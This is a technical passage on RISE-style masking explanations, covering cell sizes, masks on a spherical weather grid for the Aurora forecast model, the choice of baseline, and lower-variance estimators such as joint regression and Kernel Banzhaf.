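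Sakowicz measured the effect of cell size on 200 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet50, 4,000 masks and a keep probability of one half. Each entry gives the score for RISE, then the score for Voronoi cells.

| Cells | Width of a square cell (pixels) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56 | 0.126, 0.109 | 0.628, 0.640 | 71.3%, 75.9% |
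| 25 | 45 | 0.110, 0.101 | 0.643, 0.653 | 78.9%, 80.7% |
| 49 | 32 | 0.099, 0.096 | 0.658, 0.662 | 85.4%, 80.7% |
| 81 | 25 | 0.093, 0.090 | 0.661, 0.667 | 85.9%, 83.5% |

For RISE, most of the improvement came between 16 and 49 cells, and going to 81 added little. Voronoi cells helped most when the cells were large, and in the pointing game they did worse than squares at 49 and 81 cells. The experiment can't separate the effect of cell size from that of blur, because smaller cells also had a narrower blur.

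The right cell size depends on what the analyst wants to find. On a microscope slide 40,000 pixels wide, a 7 by 7 grid has cells about 5,700 pixels wide, too coarse to single out one gland. RISE already takes thousands of runs per slide (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*). Finer cells would require many more.

### Masks on a globe

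A global weather field is stored like an image, but its left and right edges meet, and its top and bottom edges are each a single point, the pole. GeoXplain's maps have 721 rows and 1,440 columns, spaced a quarter of a degree apart. Koprolin and colleagues used a mask grid of 18 rows by 36 columns in their tests, so each cell measures 10 degrees by 10 and covers about 1,600 points.

If the program enlarges this grid like an ordinary image, the first and last columns don't blend into each other, so neighbouring places on either side of the seam can have very different mask values. Koprolin and colleagues shift each mask in longitude and wrap values that leave one edge around to the other, which they say avoids artifacts at the dateline. In data that run from 0° to 360°, however, the seam is at the Greenwich meridian, only about 640 km west of Zurich.

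A shift moves the seam to a different longitude in each run, so no place is always next to it. Each mask still has a seam, though, unless the interpolation treats the last column as a neighbour of the first.

The width of a cell also changes with latitude. The Earth's circumference at the equator is 40,075 km, so 10 degrees of longitude there span about 1,110 km. Elsewhere, the width is that figure multiplied by the cosine of the latitude:

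| Latitude | East–west width of a 10-degree cell |
|---|---|
| Equator | 1,110 km |
| 47° (Zurich) | 759 km |
| 60° | 556 km |
| 80° | 193 km |

Every cell spans about 1,110 km from north to south. A third of the cells lie poleward of 60° but cover only 13% of the Earth's surface.

This makes the map uneven. For a broad effect in an additive model, the value on the map is proportional to the area of a cell, because the map blurs the effect over a fixed number of cells. If every square kilometre of the atmosphere had the same influence on a forecast, the values at 60° latitude would be half those at the equator, and the values at 80° about a sixth. A reader could wrongly conclude that the polar regions have little influence.

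The cells are also large compared with the features an analyst might look for. A cell at Zurich's latitude is more than twice as wide as Switzerland. The Integrated Gradients map for the Zurich forecast had a positive patch southeast of the city and a negative one near Lyon, about 335 km from Zurich. On a 10-degree grid, two such patches could easily be half a cell apart, and a RISE map would blur them together so that they largely cancelled. If the analyst's RISE map used this grid, it could agree only roughly with the Integrated Gradients map.

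Using fewer cells near the poles would make cell areas more equal. The number of cells per row could fall in proportion to the cosine of the latitude, from 36 at the equator to 21 at 55° and 3 at 85°. The grid would then have about 412 cells instead of 648, all of roughly equal area. For evenly spread effects, this would improve the ratio of effect to error by a quarter with the same number of masks.

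Another option is to scatter points evenly over the sphere, build Voronoi cells around them, and randomly rotate the whole pattern for each mask. The mask would then have the same variance everywhere, and the correlation between two places would depend only on the distance between them. Sakowicz tested Voronoi masks only on flat photographs, so their performance on a weather model is an open question.

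If the masks shift only in longitude, as Koprolin and colleagues describe, a broad effect would appear up to twice as strong along the boundaries between rows as along their centres. This would produce east-west stripes 10 degrees apart, which a meteorologist could mistake for real bands in the atmosphere. The adapter could prevent this by generating 19 rows and cutting out 18 rows' worth at a random height, as the original recipe does for photographs.

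### Levels, variables and times

The atmospheric input also has dimensions for pressure level, variable and time. Koprolin and colleagues do not mask any of them at random, and each of these choices limits what the map can show.

The adapter applies one horizontal mask to all pressure levels, so it smooths or keeps a whole column of air at once. RISE therefore returns one map for all 13 levels, from 1,000 hPa near the surface up to 50 hPa, and that map can't show whether an influence comes from 850 hPa or 500 hPa. If warm air near the surface raises the forecast and warm air higher up lowers it by the same amount, the map can show zero.

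Integrated Gradients gives a separate map for each level. When RISE highlights a region that Integrated Gradients marked at 850 hPa, the match only shows that the two methods agree on the horizontal location.

Masking whole columns has practical advantages over masking each level independently, which would raise the number of cells from 648 to 8,424. With 1,024 masks, that increase would lower the ratio of effect to error for evenly spread effects from about 1.3 to 0.35. Neighbouring levels also tend to resemble each other, so the model might recover much of what a mask hides at one level from the levels above and below. Masking the lower and upper atmosphere separately would be a compromise, since it would only double the number of cells.

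The adapter also masks one variable at a time, so its maps can't show that two variables matter only in combination. For some variables, this produces odd inputs. Smoothing only the eastward or northward component of the wind changes the wind's direction as well as its detail. Temperature and geopotential are linked because warm air takes up more height between two pressure levels than cold air. If the mask smooths only the temperature, the two no longer match, and the forecast may respond to the mismatch.

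Because the adapter masks only the later of the two input times, the map leaves out anything that Aurora uses from the state six hours earlier. Air moving at 15 metres per second travels 324 km in six hours, less than half the width of a cell at Zurich, so the earlier state often contains nearly the same information about a region. If Aurora can use the earlier state instead, the measured effects will be too small. Aurora could also respond to the sudden loss of detail between the two times as if it were a real change in the weather.

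Koprolin and colleagues chose to mask the later time because it is the current state, from which the forecast starts, and because preliminary tests gave maps that were easier to interpret, though such maps are not necessarily more accurate. Masking both times with the same pattern would show how much the forecast depends on a region when the earlier state can't supply the missing information.

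## What to put in place of the hidden parts

Every value on a RISE map compares the original content with the baseline that replaces it. With x for the original input and x′ for the baseline, the blend at location i is

Mᵢxᵢ + (1 − Mᵢ)x′ᵢ = x′ᵢ + Mᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Multiplying the input by the mask is the special case x′ = 0. For a linear model, S = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the blend gives

S = (b + Σᵢ wᵢx′ᵢ) + Σᵢ Mᵢwᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

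The first bracketed term is the model's score on the baseline alone. If the mask hides locations independently, the expected centred slope at location i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the model's sensitivity at that location times the difference between the input and the baseline there.

Masking changes nothing where the input already equals the baseline, whatever the model. A region that matches the baseline, such as a black sheep when the baseline is black, therefore has no effect of its own on the map, however much the model relies on it.

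### What zero means

Setting a pixel to zero can turn it black or grey, depending on whether the mask is applied before or after preprocessing. Many image classifiers take preprocessed images, with the average colour of the training photographs subtracted from every pixel. Masking the raw pixels fades them to black, while masking after the subtraction fades them to the average colour, a mid-grey. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, point out that Petsiuk and colleagues masked the preprocessed image, so their hidden regions were grey.

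Zero is a good replacement value for some data. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), zero marks the background in maps of defects on silicon wafers, so writing zeros over a defect erases it. Zero works less well for satellite images. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that some spectral bands rarely take the value zero in practice, and that a black patch can make a model's output unpredictable.

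In a temperature field measured in kelvin, zero is absolute zero, so a half-hidden location at 280 K would become 140 K, far colder than any weather. If the program first standardises the field, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, zero becomes the mean state. That is less extreme, but Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, warn that a weather system may never pass through its mean state.

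### One prediction against four baselines

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed how much the baseline matters in climate science. They trained a neural network to estimate the global mean temperature from a map of one year's surface temperatures. The training maps came from many runs of a climate model, and the target was the average over those runs, so the network had to ignore natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For a simulated map of 2022, the network estimated 15.4 °C. They then explained this estimate against four baselines, using Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values.

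| Baseline | Estimate for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
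| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia and North America |

The two methods gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline. Changing the baseline changed both the pattern and the size of the values. The Himalayas were prominent when 2022 was compared with 1850–1880, but not when it was compared with 0 °C. Neither map is wrong, because the regions that distinguish 2022 from a planet at 0 °C may differ from those that distinguish it from 1850–1880.

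Mamalakis and colleagues did not test RISE, but the RISE slope contains the same factor, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. They argue that a classifier needs only one baseline because its classes already supply the comparison. Their argument requires a baseline that contains no evidence for any class, and such a baseline is hard to find.

### Baselines for images

The usual replacements fail in different ways:

| Baseline | What it removes | What it leaves | What it may add |
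|---|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or white | All detail and colour | Content that already matches the constant | Patches with visible outlines, or a colour that means something to the model |
| Dataset mean | Whatever differs from the average image | Whatever is typical of the data | Grey patches and new edges |
| Blurred copy | Fine detail | Broad shapes and colours | Soft, out-of-focus objects |
| Random noise | The original content | Little or nothing | A texture that the model may mistake for an object |
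| Patch from another image | The original content | Features common to most images | New objects and abrupt joins |
| Fill generated from the surroundings | Content that the surroundings do not predict | Content that they do predict | Plausible but invented objects |

Brunke and colleagues tested how the baseline affects RISE, using ImageNet photographs, ResNet50 and 16,384 masks per map. They compared five baselines: black, grey, white, the training-set mean colour and a blurred copy of the photograph. They blurred with a standard deviation of 10 pixels because the classifier could often still recognise photographs blurred with the 3 or 5 pixels used in earlier work. They kept only photographs for which independent sets of masks gave similar maps, to avoid mistaking noise for an effect of the baseline.

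Brunke and colleagues show that changing the baseline can change which part of an object looks important. In one photograph, it changed how many people the map highlighted. In another, the brightest part of the map moved from a bird's left wing to its feet. They concluded that methods of this kind are too unreliable for practical use, but their evidence is insufficient for that conclusion because they show four examples and don't report how often the maps disagree.

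Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, explain how some of these disagreements arise. They used a network that finds floodwater in satellite radar images, replaced one image patch at a time in five ways, and measured how the predicted probability of water changed elsewhere in the flooded area.

Water usually looks dark on radar, so filling a patch of dry land with the darkest value in the image made it look like water, and land generally had higher values than water in the resulting maps. With the average value of dry land as the baseline, water supported the prediction in some groups of images and counted against it in others. Shuffling the pixels inside each patch kept their brightness but destroyed their arrangement, and those maps highlighted the shoreline. Random noise was also unreliable, because the network classified noisy regions as water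 regardless of what they had contained before.

Schlegel and Hänsch also inserted random patches from other images and averaged the maps over several draws. The result resembled the map for the dry-land average. A linear model would behave the same way, because averaging wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) over random baselines gives wᵢ(xᵢ − E[x′ᵢ]), and most images in this dataset are mostly land.

### Whether masking removes the evidence

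Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, tried to measure how well a baseline represents absence. They split a model's score into *AND patterns*, contributions that appear only when every region in a set, such as a bird's forehead, eyes and beak, is visible. With a good baseline, hiding the beak should remove every pattern that includes it without creating new ones.

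Their measure adds up the strength of all the patterns in masked images, subtracts the strength found in pure noise, and divides by the total for the original images. Lower values are better. They tested 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and 20 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, each divided into an 8 by 8 grid.

| Baseline | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
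| Dataset mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred copy | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Samples that fit the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The dataset mean was the best of the conventional baselines for digits and the worst for photographs, so a baseline that works on one kind of image may fail on another. Ren and colleagues found the learned baseline by searching for values that suppress simple patterns, so its good score on a measure of how many patterns remain is expected.

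One of their examples shows that a baseline can even reverse the sign of an effect. With its scale factor set to 1, the model is

S = (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3)

and the input is (3, 4), which gives a score of 1. With a baseline of (2, 3), the score is 1 when both inputs are visible and 0 otherwise. At a keep probability of one half, each input has a main effect of 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 1), the score is 2 when both inputs are hidden, −2 when only the first is visible, −1 when only the second is visible, and 1 when both are. Showing the first input then changes the score by −4 or +2, so its main effect is −1. For the second input the changes are −3 and +3, and its main effect is 0.

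Ren and colleagues regard (2, 3) as the correct baseline because it gives the simplest description of the model. Mamalakis and colleagues' argument instead supports (1, 1), the baseline that produces a score of 2, for someone who wants to know why the score is 1 and not 2. Simplicity is a reasonable criterion if the aim is to represent absence, but a temperature field has no natural absent state.

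### The smoothed baseline for weather fields

The Aurora adapter smooths the field with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with an average of its surroundings, weighted by a bell curve. Koprolin and colleagues list a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees for the smoothed baseline in their Integrated Gradients tests. At Zurich's latitude, that is about 280 km north to south and 190 km east to west. The smoothing wraps around the globe in longitude and reflects the field at the poles.

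A RISE map made with this baseline tests local departures from the smoothed field. Take a single line of latitude where the temperature is normally 280 K, and add a bell-shaped warm anomaly that reaches 285 K at its centre. If the anomaly has a standard deviation of w degrees, smoothing lowers its peak from 5 K to

5 · w / √(w² + 2.5²)

The smoothed peak is 4.85 K for a wide anomaly (w = 10) and 1.86 K for a narrow one (w = 1). The table shows the difference between the original and the baseline at the centre.

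| Baseline | Wide anomaly (K) | Narrow anomaly (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 K | 285 | 285 |
| Normal temperature, 280 K | 5 | 5 |
| Smoothed field | 0.15 | 3.14 |

Suppose the forecast rises by 0.1 K for every extra kelvin at the centre and depends on nothing else. Both anomalies raise the forecast by 0.5 K relative to normal conditions. Relative to the smoothed field, the narrow anomaly raises it by 0.31 K and the wide one by only 0.015 K. So a broad warm region could be the main reason for a warm forecast and still score near zero.

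Smoothing also spreads the narrow anomaly's warmth outwards. Three degrees from its centre, the original field is 0.06 K above normal, but the smoothed field is 1.00 K above. Keeping the original value there instead of the smoothed one therefore lowers the temperature by 0.94 K. If warmth at that location raises the forecast, the location gets a negative effect, even though the air there is almost normal.

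These positive and negative departures largely cancel within large mask cells. Over a 10-degree stretch centred on the anomaly, the average departure from the smoothed field is 0.08 K for the narrow anomaly and 0.13 K for the wide one. RISE would detect very little of either if the forecast responds linearly and equally to every point in that stretch. On the 10-degree grid that Koprolin and colleagues used, the map mostly shows where the forecast depends more on some parts of a cell than on others, or where the model's response is nonlinear.

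The smoothed field stays close to the real weather and never introduces an absurd temperature. Higgs and colleagues suggest other baselines for such systems, including the average for the time of year, a reference forecast, and another member of an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The seasonal average would let RISE detect the broad warm region. A second ensemble member would show which differences between two possible states of the atmosphere matter to the forecast. Either could differ from the actual weather much more than the smoothed field does, which would create steeper artificial gradients where the mask changes from kept to hidden. Higgs and colleagues also recommend changing physically linked variables together so the altered fields remain consistent with each other.

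### The objection that masked inputs are unnatural

A network learns from ordinary photographs or weather data, so its response to inputs with parts replaced could be arbitrary. A lower score might then reflect the strangeness of the input rather than the loss of evidence. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, raise this problem for tests that mask pixels and say the size of its effect is unclear.

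*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) examined 11 baselines on image classifiers. It used the drop in the classifier's raw outputs to measure how much information each baseline removed, and the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features to measure how unnatural the altered images were. Among the conventional baselines, those that removed more information also produced less natural images. Even when the baseline filled the whole image, the classifier confidently named a class in most cases.

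**Realistic replacements.** *Inpainting* uses a generative model to fill the hidden region with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that this keeps the altered images within the range of natural ones. A related approach samples replacement values that fit the visible parts, but Sarpong and Commey note that this requires a model of how those values are distributed.

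Realistic fill can defeat the purpose of masking, as Picard and colleagues show with a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. An inpainting model given some of the snow will fill the hidden background with more snow, so the score hardly changes and the map misses the evidence that the classifier used. With realistic fill, the slope measures the information a region gives the model beyond what its surroundings already imply.

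**Discounting unnatural inputs.** *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposed RISE+, which keeps the usual masks but gives each masked image an *inlier score* sₖ. A second network computes this score from the image's similarity to the closest class that network learned in training. The original photograph gets 1, a completely grey image gets 0, and most masked images fall in between. RISE+ then sums the masks with weights Sₖ · sₖ instead of Sₖ. Training the second network on ImageNet took 144 hours on four GPUs.

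The results were mixed. On ImageNet with ResNet50, the deletion score improved slightly, from 0.116 to 0.113 (lower is better). On the smaller Pascal VOC collection, it worsened from 0.187 to 0.212. RISE+ did better on both under a modified deletion test, but that test multiplies the model's output by the same inlier score. In a separate study, 39 people judged ten images chosen because the two maps visibly differed, and they preferred the RISE+ maps on all five criteria, including trust and understanding. Their preferences cannot show which map describes the classifier better.

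The formula is also flawed, because multiplying a score by 0.2 treats the run as one in which the classifier gave a low probability, rather than giving the run less weight. If the classifier returned 0.9 for every masked image, no region would affect its output, but the products 0.9 · sₖ would still vary. The map would show which regions make the photograph look normal to the second network.

This affects the case where Qiu and colleagues report the largest gains. For about 7.4% of images, the ordinary RISE map closely resembled the average of the masks, which they attribute to scores that barely change from run to run. That is the noise from the constant offset, which the centred slope removes without a second network. To discount unnatural inputs as well, an analyst could fit the slope by weighted least squares, with sₖ as the weight of run k, and constant scores would then give a slope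 of zero.

Another option is to retrain the model on masked inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Gevaert and colleagues object that the retrained model can rely on different evidence, and may even learn from the shape of the masked area, so the map would explain a different model. Picard and colleagues instead search for a baseline image that sets the classifier's last internal layer to zero. Their baseline balanced removing information and looking natural better than conventional ones did, but finding it requires more than black-box access.

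With any of these approaches, a single map still mixes the effect of removing old evidence with the effect of adding new evidence. Running the model once on the baseline alone at least shows whether the baseline itself produces a high score. Repeating the map with a second baseline requires another full set of runs, and is most informative when the two baselines have different faults, as a blurred copy and patches from other images do.

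## How many masks are needed, and estimators that need fewer

Petsiuk and colleagues used trial and error to choose 4,000 masks for one image classifier and 8,000 for another. The number needed depends on how noisy the centred slope is, which an analyst can estimate from the runs. The same calculation shows where the noise comes from, and several newer estimators reduce it without extra runs.

### The standard error of a centred slope

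Write the score of run k as a straight line in the mask value at location i, plus a residual eₖ for everything the line misses:

Sₖ = α + βᵢMᵢₖ + eₖ

Putting this into the formula for the centred slope removes α and leaves the true slope plus an error:

centred slope at i = βᵢ + Σₖ eₖ(Mᵢₖ − M̄ᵢ) / Σₖ (Mᵢₖ − M̄ᵢ)²

Let σₑ be the standard deviation of the residuals and σ_M that of the mask. If the residuals spread about equally at every mask value, the sum on top has a standard deviation of about σₑ · σ_M · √N. The sum below is close to N · σ_M². Dividing one by the other gives the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the value that unlimited masks would give:

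standard error ≈ σₑ / (σ_M · √N)

At a keep probability of one half, σ_M is 1/2 for binary masks and about 1/3 for smooth, randomly shifted ones. If a class probability varies by 0.2 around the line, 4,000 smooth masks give a standard error of 0.2 · 3 / √4,000, or about 0.0095. Halving that error would take 16,000 masks.

A program can compute a standard error for every location from the runs it already has. But on a grid of 648 cells, about 30 would lie more than two standard errors from zero by chance if no cell had an effect. Keeping the chance of even one such false alarm at about 5% requires a threshold of about four standard errors.

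Aurora is deterministic, so the residuals don't come from the model. They come from the other regions, which the masks also hide at random. Take an additive model with independent binary cells, where cell j has effect βⱼ. The residual variance for cell i is p(1 − p) times the sum of the other squared effects. The mask variance is also p(1 − p), so the factor cancels:

standard error at i ≈ √(Σⱼ≠ᵢ βⱼ² / N)

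Centring removes the constant offset from this formula but leaves the effects of all the other regions. If one cell has an effect of 0.5 and the other 48 have none, the estimate for each of those 48 has a standard error of 0.008 with 4,000 masks. The noise is largest in cells with no effect, which is why a strong object can leave faint blotches all over the background.

### How quickly the Aurora maps settle

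Koprolin and colleagues measured the noise by drawing two independent series of masks on the 18 by 36 grid and comparing the resulting maps after 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 masks. The average correlation between the two series rose from about 0.06 to 0.68. They also report a "self-correlation" that rose from about 0.30 to 1.00, but don't define it.

They did not fit a curve to these figures, but a simple one reproduces them. Suppose each map is a fixed pattern plus noise whose variance shrinks as 1/N. Two maps from independent masks share only the pattern, so their correlation is

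r = 1 / (1 + a / N)

where a is the ratio of noise variance to pattern variance for a single mask. Setting r to 0.68 at 1,024 masks gives a ≈ 482. At 32 masks the formula then gives 0.06, as observed.

It also suggests what the self-correlation is. If Koprolin and colleagues compared each early map with the final map of the same series, the early masks would be part of both. The expected correlation is then

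√((1 + a / 1,024) / (1 + a / N))

which is 0.30 at 32 masks, again as observed. At 1,024 masks it has to be 1, because the final map is being compared with itself. On this reading, the 1.00 is no evidence that the map has converged, and 0.68 is the figure to go by.

The correlation between a map and the noise-free pattern is √r, which is higher than r because only the map is noisy. The table extends the curve beyond the tested range.

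| Masks | Correlation between independent maps | Correlation with the noise-free pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 256 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 1,024 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 4,300 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 9,200 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

So reaching a correlation of 0.9 would take about 4,300 masks. The adapter masks one variable at a time, so maps for temperature, humidity and geopotential would need about 13,000 runs of Aurora. These are rough estimates, since the curve has one free parameter and the correlations are averages over a few forecasts that may differ a lot.

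The figure of 4,300 happens to be close to the 4,000 and 8,000 masks of the original paper, but the grids are very different. For an additive model with independent cells whose effects average out to zero, a equals the number of cells, which would be 648 for the weather grid, not far from the fitted 482, and 49 for the paper's 7 by 7 grid. With a = 49, 4,000 masks would give a correlation of 0.99. Interactions in real classifiers add noise, and Petsiuk and colleagues found some of their maps noisy. Their benchmark scores barely changed between three sets of masks (the deletion score for ResNet50 had a standard deviation of 0.0005), but these scores are averages over a whole collection of photographs, which hides the noise in any one map.

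An analyst can run the same check on a new forecast without extra runs by splitting the masks into two halves and making a map from each. If the two maps have a correlation of r, the curve implies that the map from all the masks would have a correlation of 2r / (1 + r) with another map made from the same number of masks. For example, a correlation of 0.52 between the halves implies 0.68 for the full set.

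### Subtracting what is already known

Researchers who estimate Banzhaf values have worked on the same noise problem under other names. Their simplest method draws random pairs of masks that differ in only one region and averages the change in the score. The other regions are in the same state in both runs, so their additive effects cancel. But each pair gives information about only one region, so 4,000 runs split among 49 regions would give about 41 pairs per region.

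*Maximum sample reuse* instead uses every run for every region, with the same formula as debiased RISE. Witter and colleagues point out that its variance grows with the square of the score, which is usually much larger than the square of the difference in score between two similar masks.

At a keep probability of one half, the formula weights each score by +2 or −2. These weights average to zero, so subtracting a constant c from every score doesn't change the expected result. It does change the noise, which depends on

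E[(S − c)²] = Var(S) + (E[S] − c)²

The best constant to subtract is therefore the mean score, which is the one centring uses. Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove this in *Adalina* for the Shapley and Banzhaf values, and show that estimating the mean from the same runs adds a small error that shrinks as 1/N².

The next step is to subtract something better than a constant. Let h be any simple function that predicts the score from the mask. Main effects are linear, so

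main effect for S = main effect for h + main effect for (S − h)

If h is simple enough, its main effects can be computed exactly. Only the effects of the remainder S − h then need to be estimated by random sampling, and the noise in those estimates depends on how much the remainder varies. This method is called *regression adjustment*. A poor choice of h makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided that h comes from runs other than those used for the correction.

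*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that one formula gives the leading error of plain sample reuse, differences between group means, least-squares fits and explicit adjustments. These methods differ only in how they draw their masks and in h, which is implicit in some of them. The formula becomes accurate once the number of runs exceeds the number of regions by a logarithmic factor.

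The table shows this calculation for an invented forecast near 280 K, with 49 independent cells and 1,024 binary masks. The additive effects make the score vary by 0.10 K from run to run, and the interactions by 0.03 K.

| What the estimator subtracts | What remains as noise | Standard error of one cell (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (sample reuse, debiased RISE) | The whole score | 17.5 |
| The mean score (centred slope) | Other cells' effects and interactions | 0.0065 |
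| A linear model of all cells (joint regression) | Interactions | 0.0019 |
| A fitted tree model | Whatever the tree fails to predict | Lower still if the tree predicts some interactions |

Centring brings by far the largest gain here. The later steps matter relatively more on a classifier's probability, where the offset is about as large as the effects.

### Joint regression

A centred slope comes from a separate line for each location. *Joint regression* fits one equation to all the cells at once:

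S ≈ b₀ + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂ + … + bₙMₙ

The earlier example with four masks shows what this changes. The true effects were 2 K for region 1 and 0 for region 2, but the centred slopes were 2 and 1, because the masks happened to show the two regions together too often. Least squares turns the same four runs into two equations, whose coefficients are sums of products of deviations from the mean:

0.75 · b₁ + 0.5 · b₂ = 1.5

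0.5 · b₁ + 1 · b₂ = 1

The separate slopes, 1.5 / 0.75 = 2 and 1 / 1 = 1, ignore the 0.5 terms, which measure how much the two masks varied together. Solving the equations together gives b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 0. The second coefficient is 0 because region 1 alone accounts for the full value of 1 in the second equation (0.5 · 2 = 1).

Liu and colleagues turned this into an estimator called Kernel Banzhaf. They code each region as +½ when visible and −½ when hidden, and prove that the least-squares fit over all 2ⁿ masks has the Banzhaf values as its coefficients. The proof uses the fact that any two regions are in the same state in half of all masks and in opposite states in the other half, so the products of their codes sum to zero. Each coefficient is therefore the same as if its region were fitted alone. In a random sample of masks, the products don't quite cancel, and solving for all the coefficients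 together corrects for that.

By their second theorem, a number of runs proportional to n log(n/δ) + n/(δε) is enough for the sampled fit to have, with probability at least 1 − δ, a squared error over all masks of at most 1 + ε times the best possible. The squared error of the estimated Banzhaf values is then at most ε · γ times the squared size of the true values, where γ compares the part of the score that the linear fit misses with the part it captures. If the score were exactly additive, γ would be zero, and the estimates would be exact once the runs included n linearly independent masks.

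Kernel Banzhaf has no intercept, however, so the constant offset counts as fitting error in γ. For the invented forecast above, γ would be about 7.8 million, which makes the guarantee useless. Centring the scores first would reduce it to about 0.09. The missing intercept can also make the estimate itself badly wrong. On the four unpaired masks above, a fit without an intercept gives about 377 for region 1 and −187 for region 2. Kernel Banzhaf avoids this second problem by drawing its masks in complementary pairs.

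Liu and colleagues tested the estimator on eight tabular datasets, using decision-tree models because software can compute their Banzhaf values exactly. Each method had 20 runs per feature. The table entries are median squared errors divided by the squared size of the true values. The difference of means is the centred slope for binary masks. The column beside the difference of means gives the error expected from the other features' effects alone, (n − 1) / N.

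| Data | Features | Expected | Difference of means | One feature at a time | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.044 | 0.0368 | 0.0173 | 0.0006 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.046 | 0.0482 | 0.0116 | 0.0006 |
| Bank | 16 | 0.047 | 0.0512 | 0.0169 | 0.0012 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.048 | 0.0511 | 0.0158 | 0.0009 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.049 | 0.0496 | 0.0019 | 0.0000 |
| BRCA | 100 | 0.050 | 0.0533 | 0.0114 | 0.0005 |
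| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.050 | 0.0547 | 0.0123 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.050 | 0.0553 | 0.0155 | 0.0012 |

The difference of means has an error close to the value in the expected column on every dataset, so nearly all of its error comes from the other features. Joint regression removes most of that error. The difference of means would need roughly 40 to 110 times as many runs to match Kernel Banzhaf, except on NHANES, where Kernel Banzhaf's error rounds to zero.

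The joint fit's advantage over separate slopes shrinks when there are few runs, because it estimates n coefficients from the same N scores. Its error behaves roughly as if it had only N − n runs. It beats separate slopes only if the additive part of the model explains more than n / N of the variance in the scores. That threshold is about 1% with 49 cells and 4,000 masks, but 63% with 648 cells and 1,024 masks.

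### Paired masks

*Paired masks* are a mask M and its complement 1 − M, both run through the model. At a keep probability of one half, their weights in debiased RISE are equal and opposite, so together they contribute

4 · (Mᵢ − ½) · [S(M) − S(1 − M)]

Any constant in the score cancels within the pair, for both smooth and binary masks. The mean mask value at each location is also exactly one half, so the offset in the original RISE average is the same everywhere. Pairing the masks therefore removes the 280 K noise even in software that offers only the original estimator. This fails at keep probabilities other than one half, because the complement of a mask that keeps 70% keeps only 30%.

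Once the scores are centred, pairing can make a map worse. In an additive model, a mask that raises the score by 0.1 above the mean has a complement that lowers it by 0.1. The second run adds no information, so the squared error of the separate slopes doubles for the same number of runs. Li and colleagues' general condition is that, apart from a small correction, pairing helps centred estimates only if a mask and its complement tend to give scores on the same side of the mean.

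Switching every region between visible and hidden doesn't change whether two regions are in the same state, so their interaction adds the same amount to both scores and cancels in the difference. Pairing therefore suits joint regression, where the noise left after removing additive effects comes mostly from interactions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, pairing made Kernel Banzhaf more accurate.

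Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that pairing also improves the accuracy of KernelSHAP, a joint regression that estimates Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same Shapley values as a paired fit with an extra term for every pair of features. On a 7 by 7 grid, that larger fit would have 1,176 more coefficients.

### Subtracting a fitted tree

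A linear model can't predict interactions, so its errors stop shrinking at some point however many runs it learns from. Regression MSR, by Witter and colleagues, allows h to be any model whose main effects software can compute exactly, including a large collection of decision trees. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on random masks and divide the runs into ten parts.
2. Leave out one part and fit h to the other nine.
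3. Compute the exact values for h.
4. Use the part left out to estimate the values for S − h, and add them to those for h.
5. Repeat for each part and average the ten results.

*Cross-fitting*, which keeps the fitting and correcting runs apart, makes the estimate unbiased. It also made the estimate more accurate in 90 of 112 comparisons with trees, but made little difference with linear models.

Witter and colleagues tested the method on eight tabular datasets. For Shapley values, with 40 runs per feature, the best earlier method, Leverage SHAP, had 3.4 times the average squared error of the tree version. Kernel SHAP had 6.5 times the tree version's error, and Permutation SHAP had 11 times. Across a wider family of values, the best earlier estimator in the comparison had 390 times the tree version's error.

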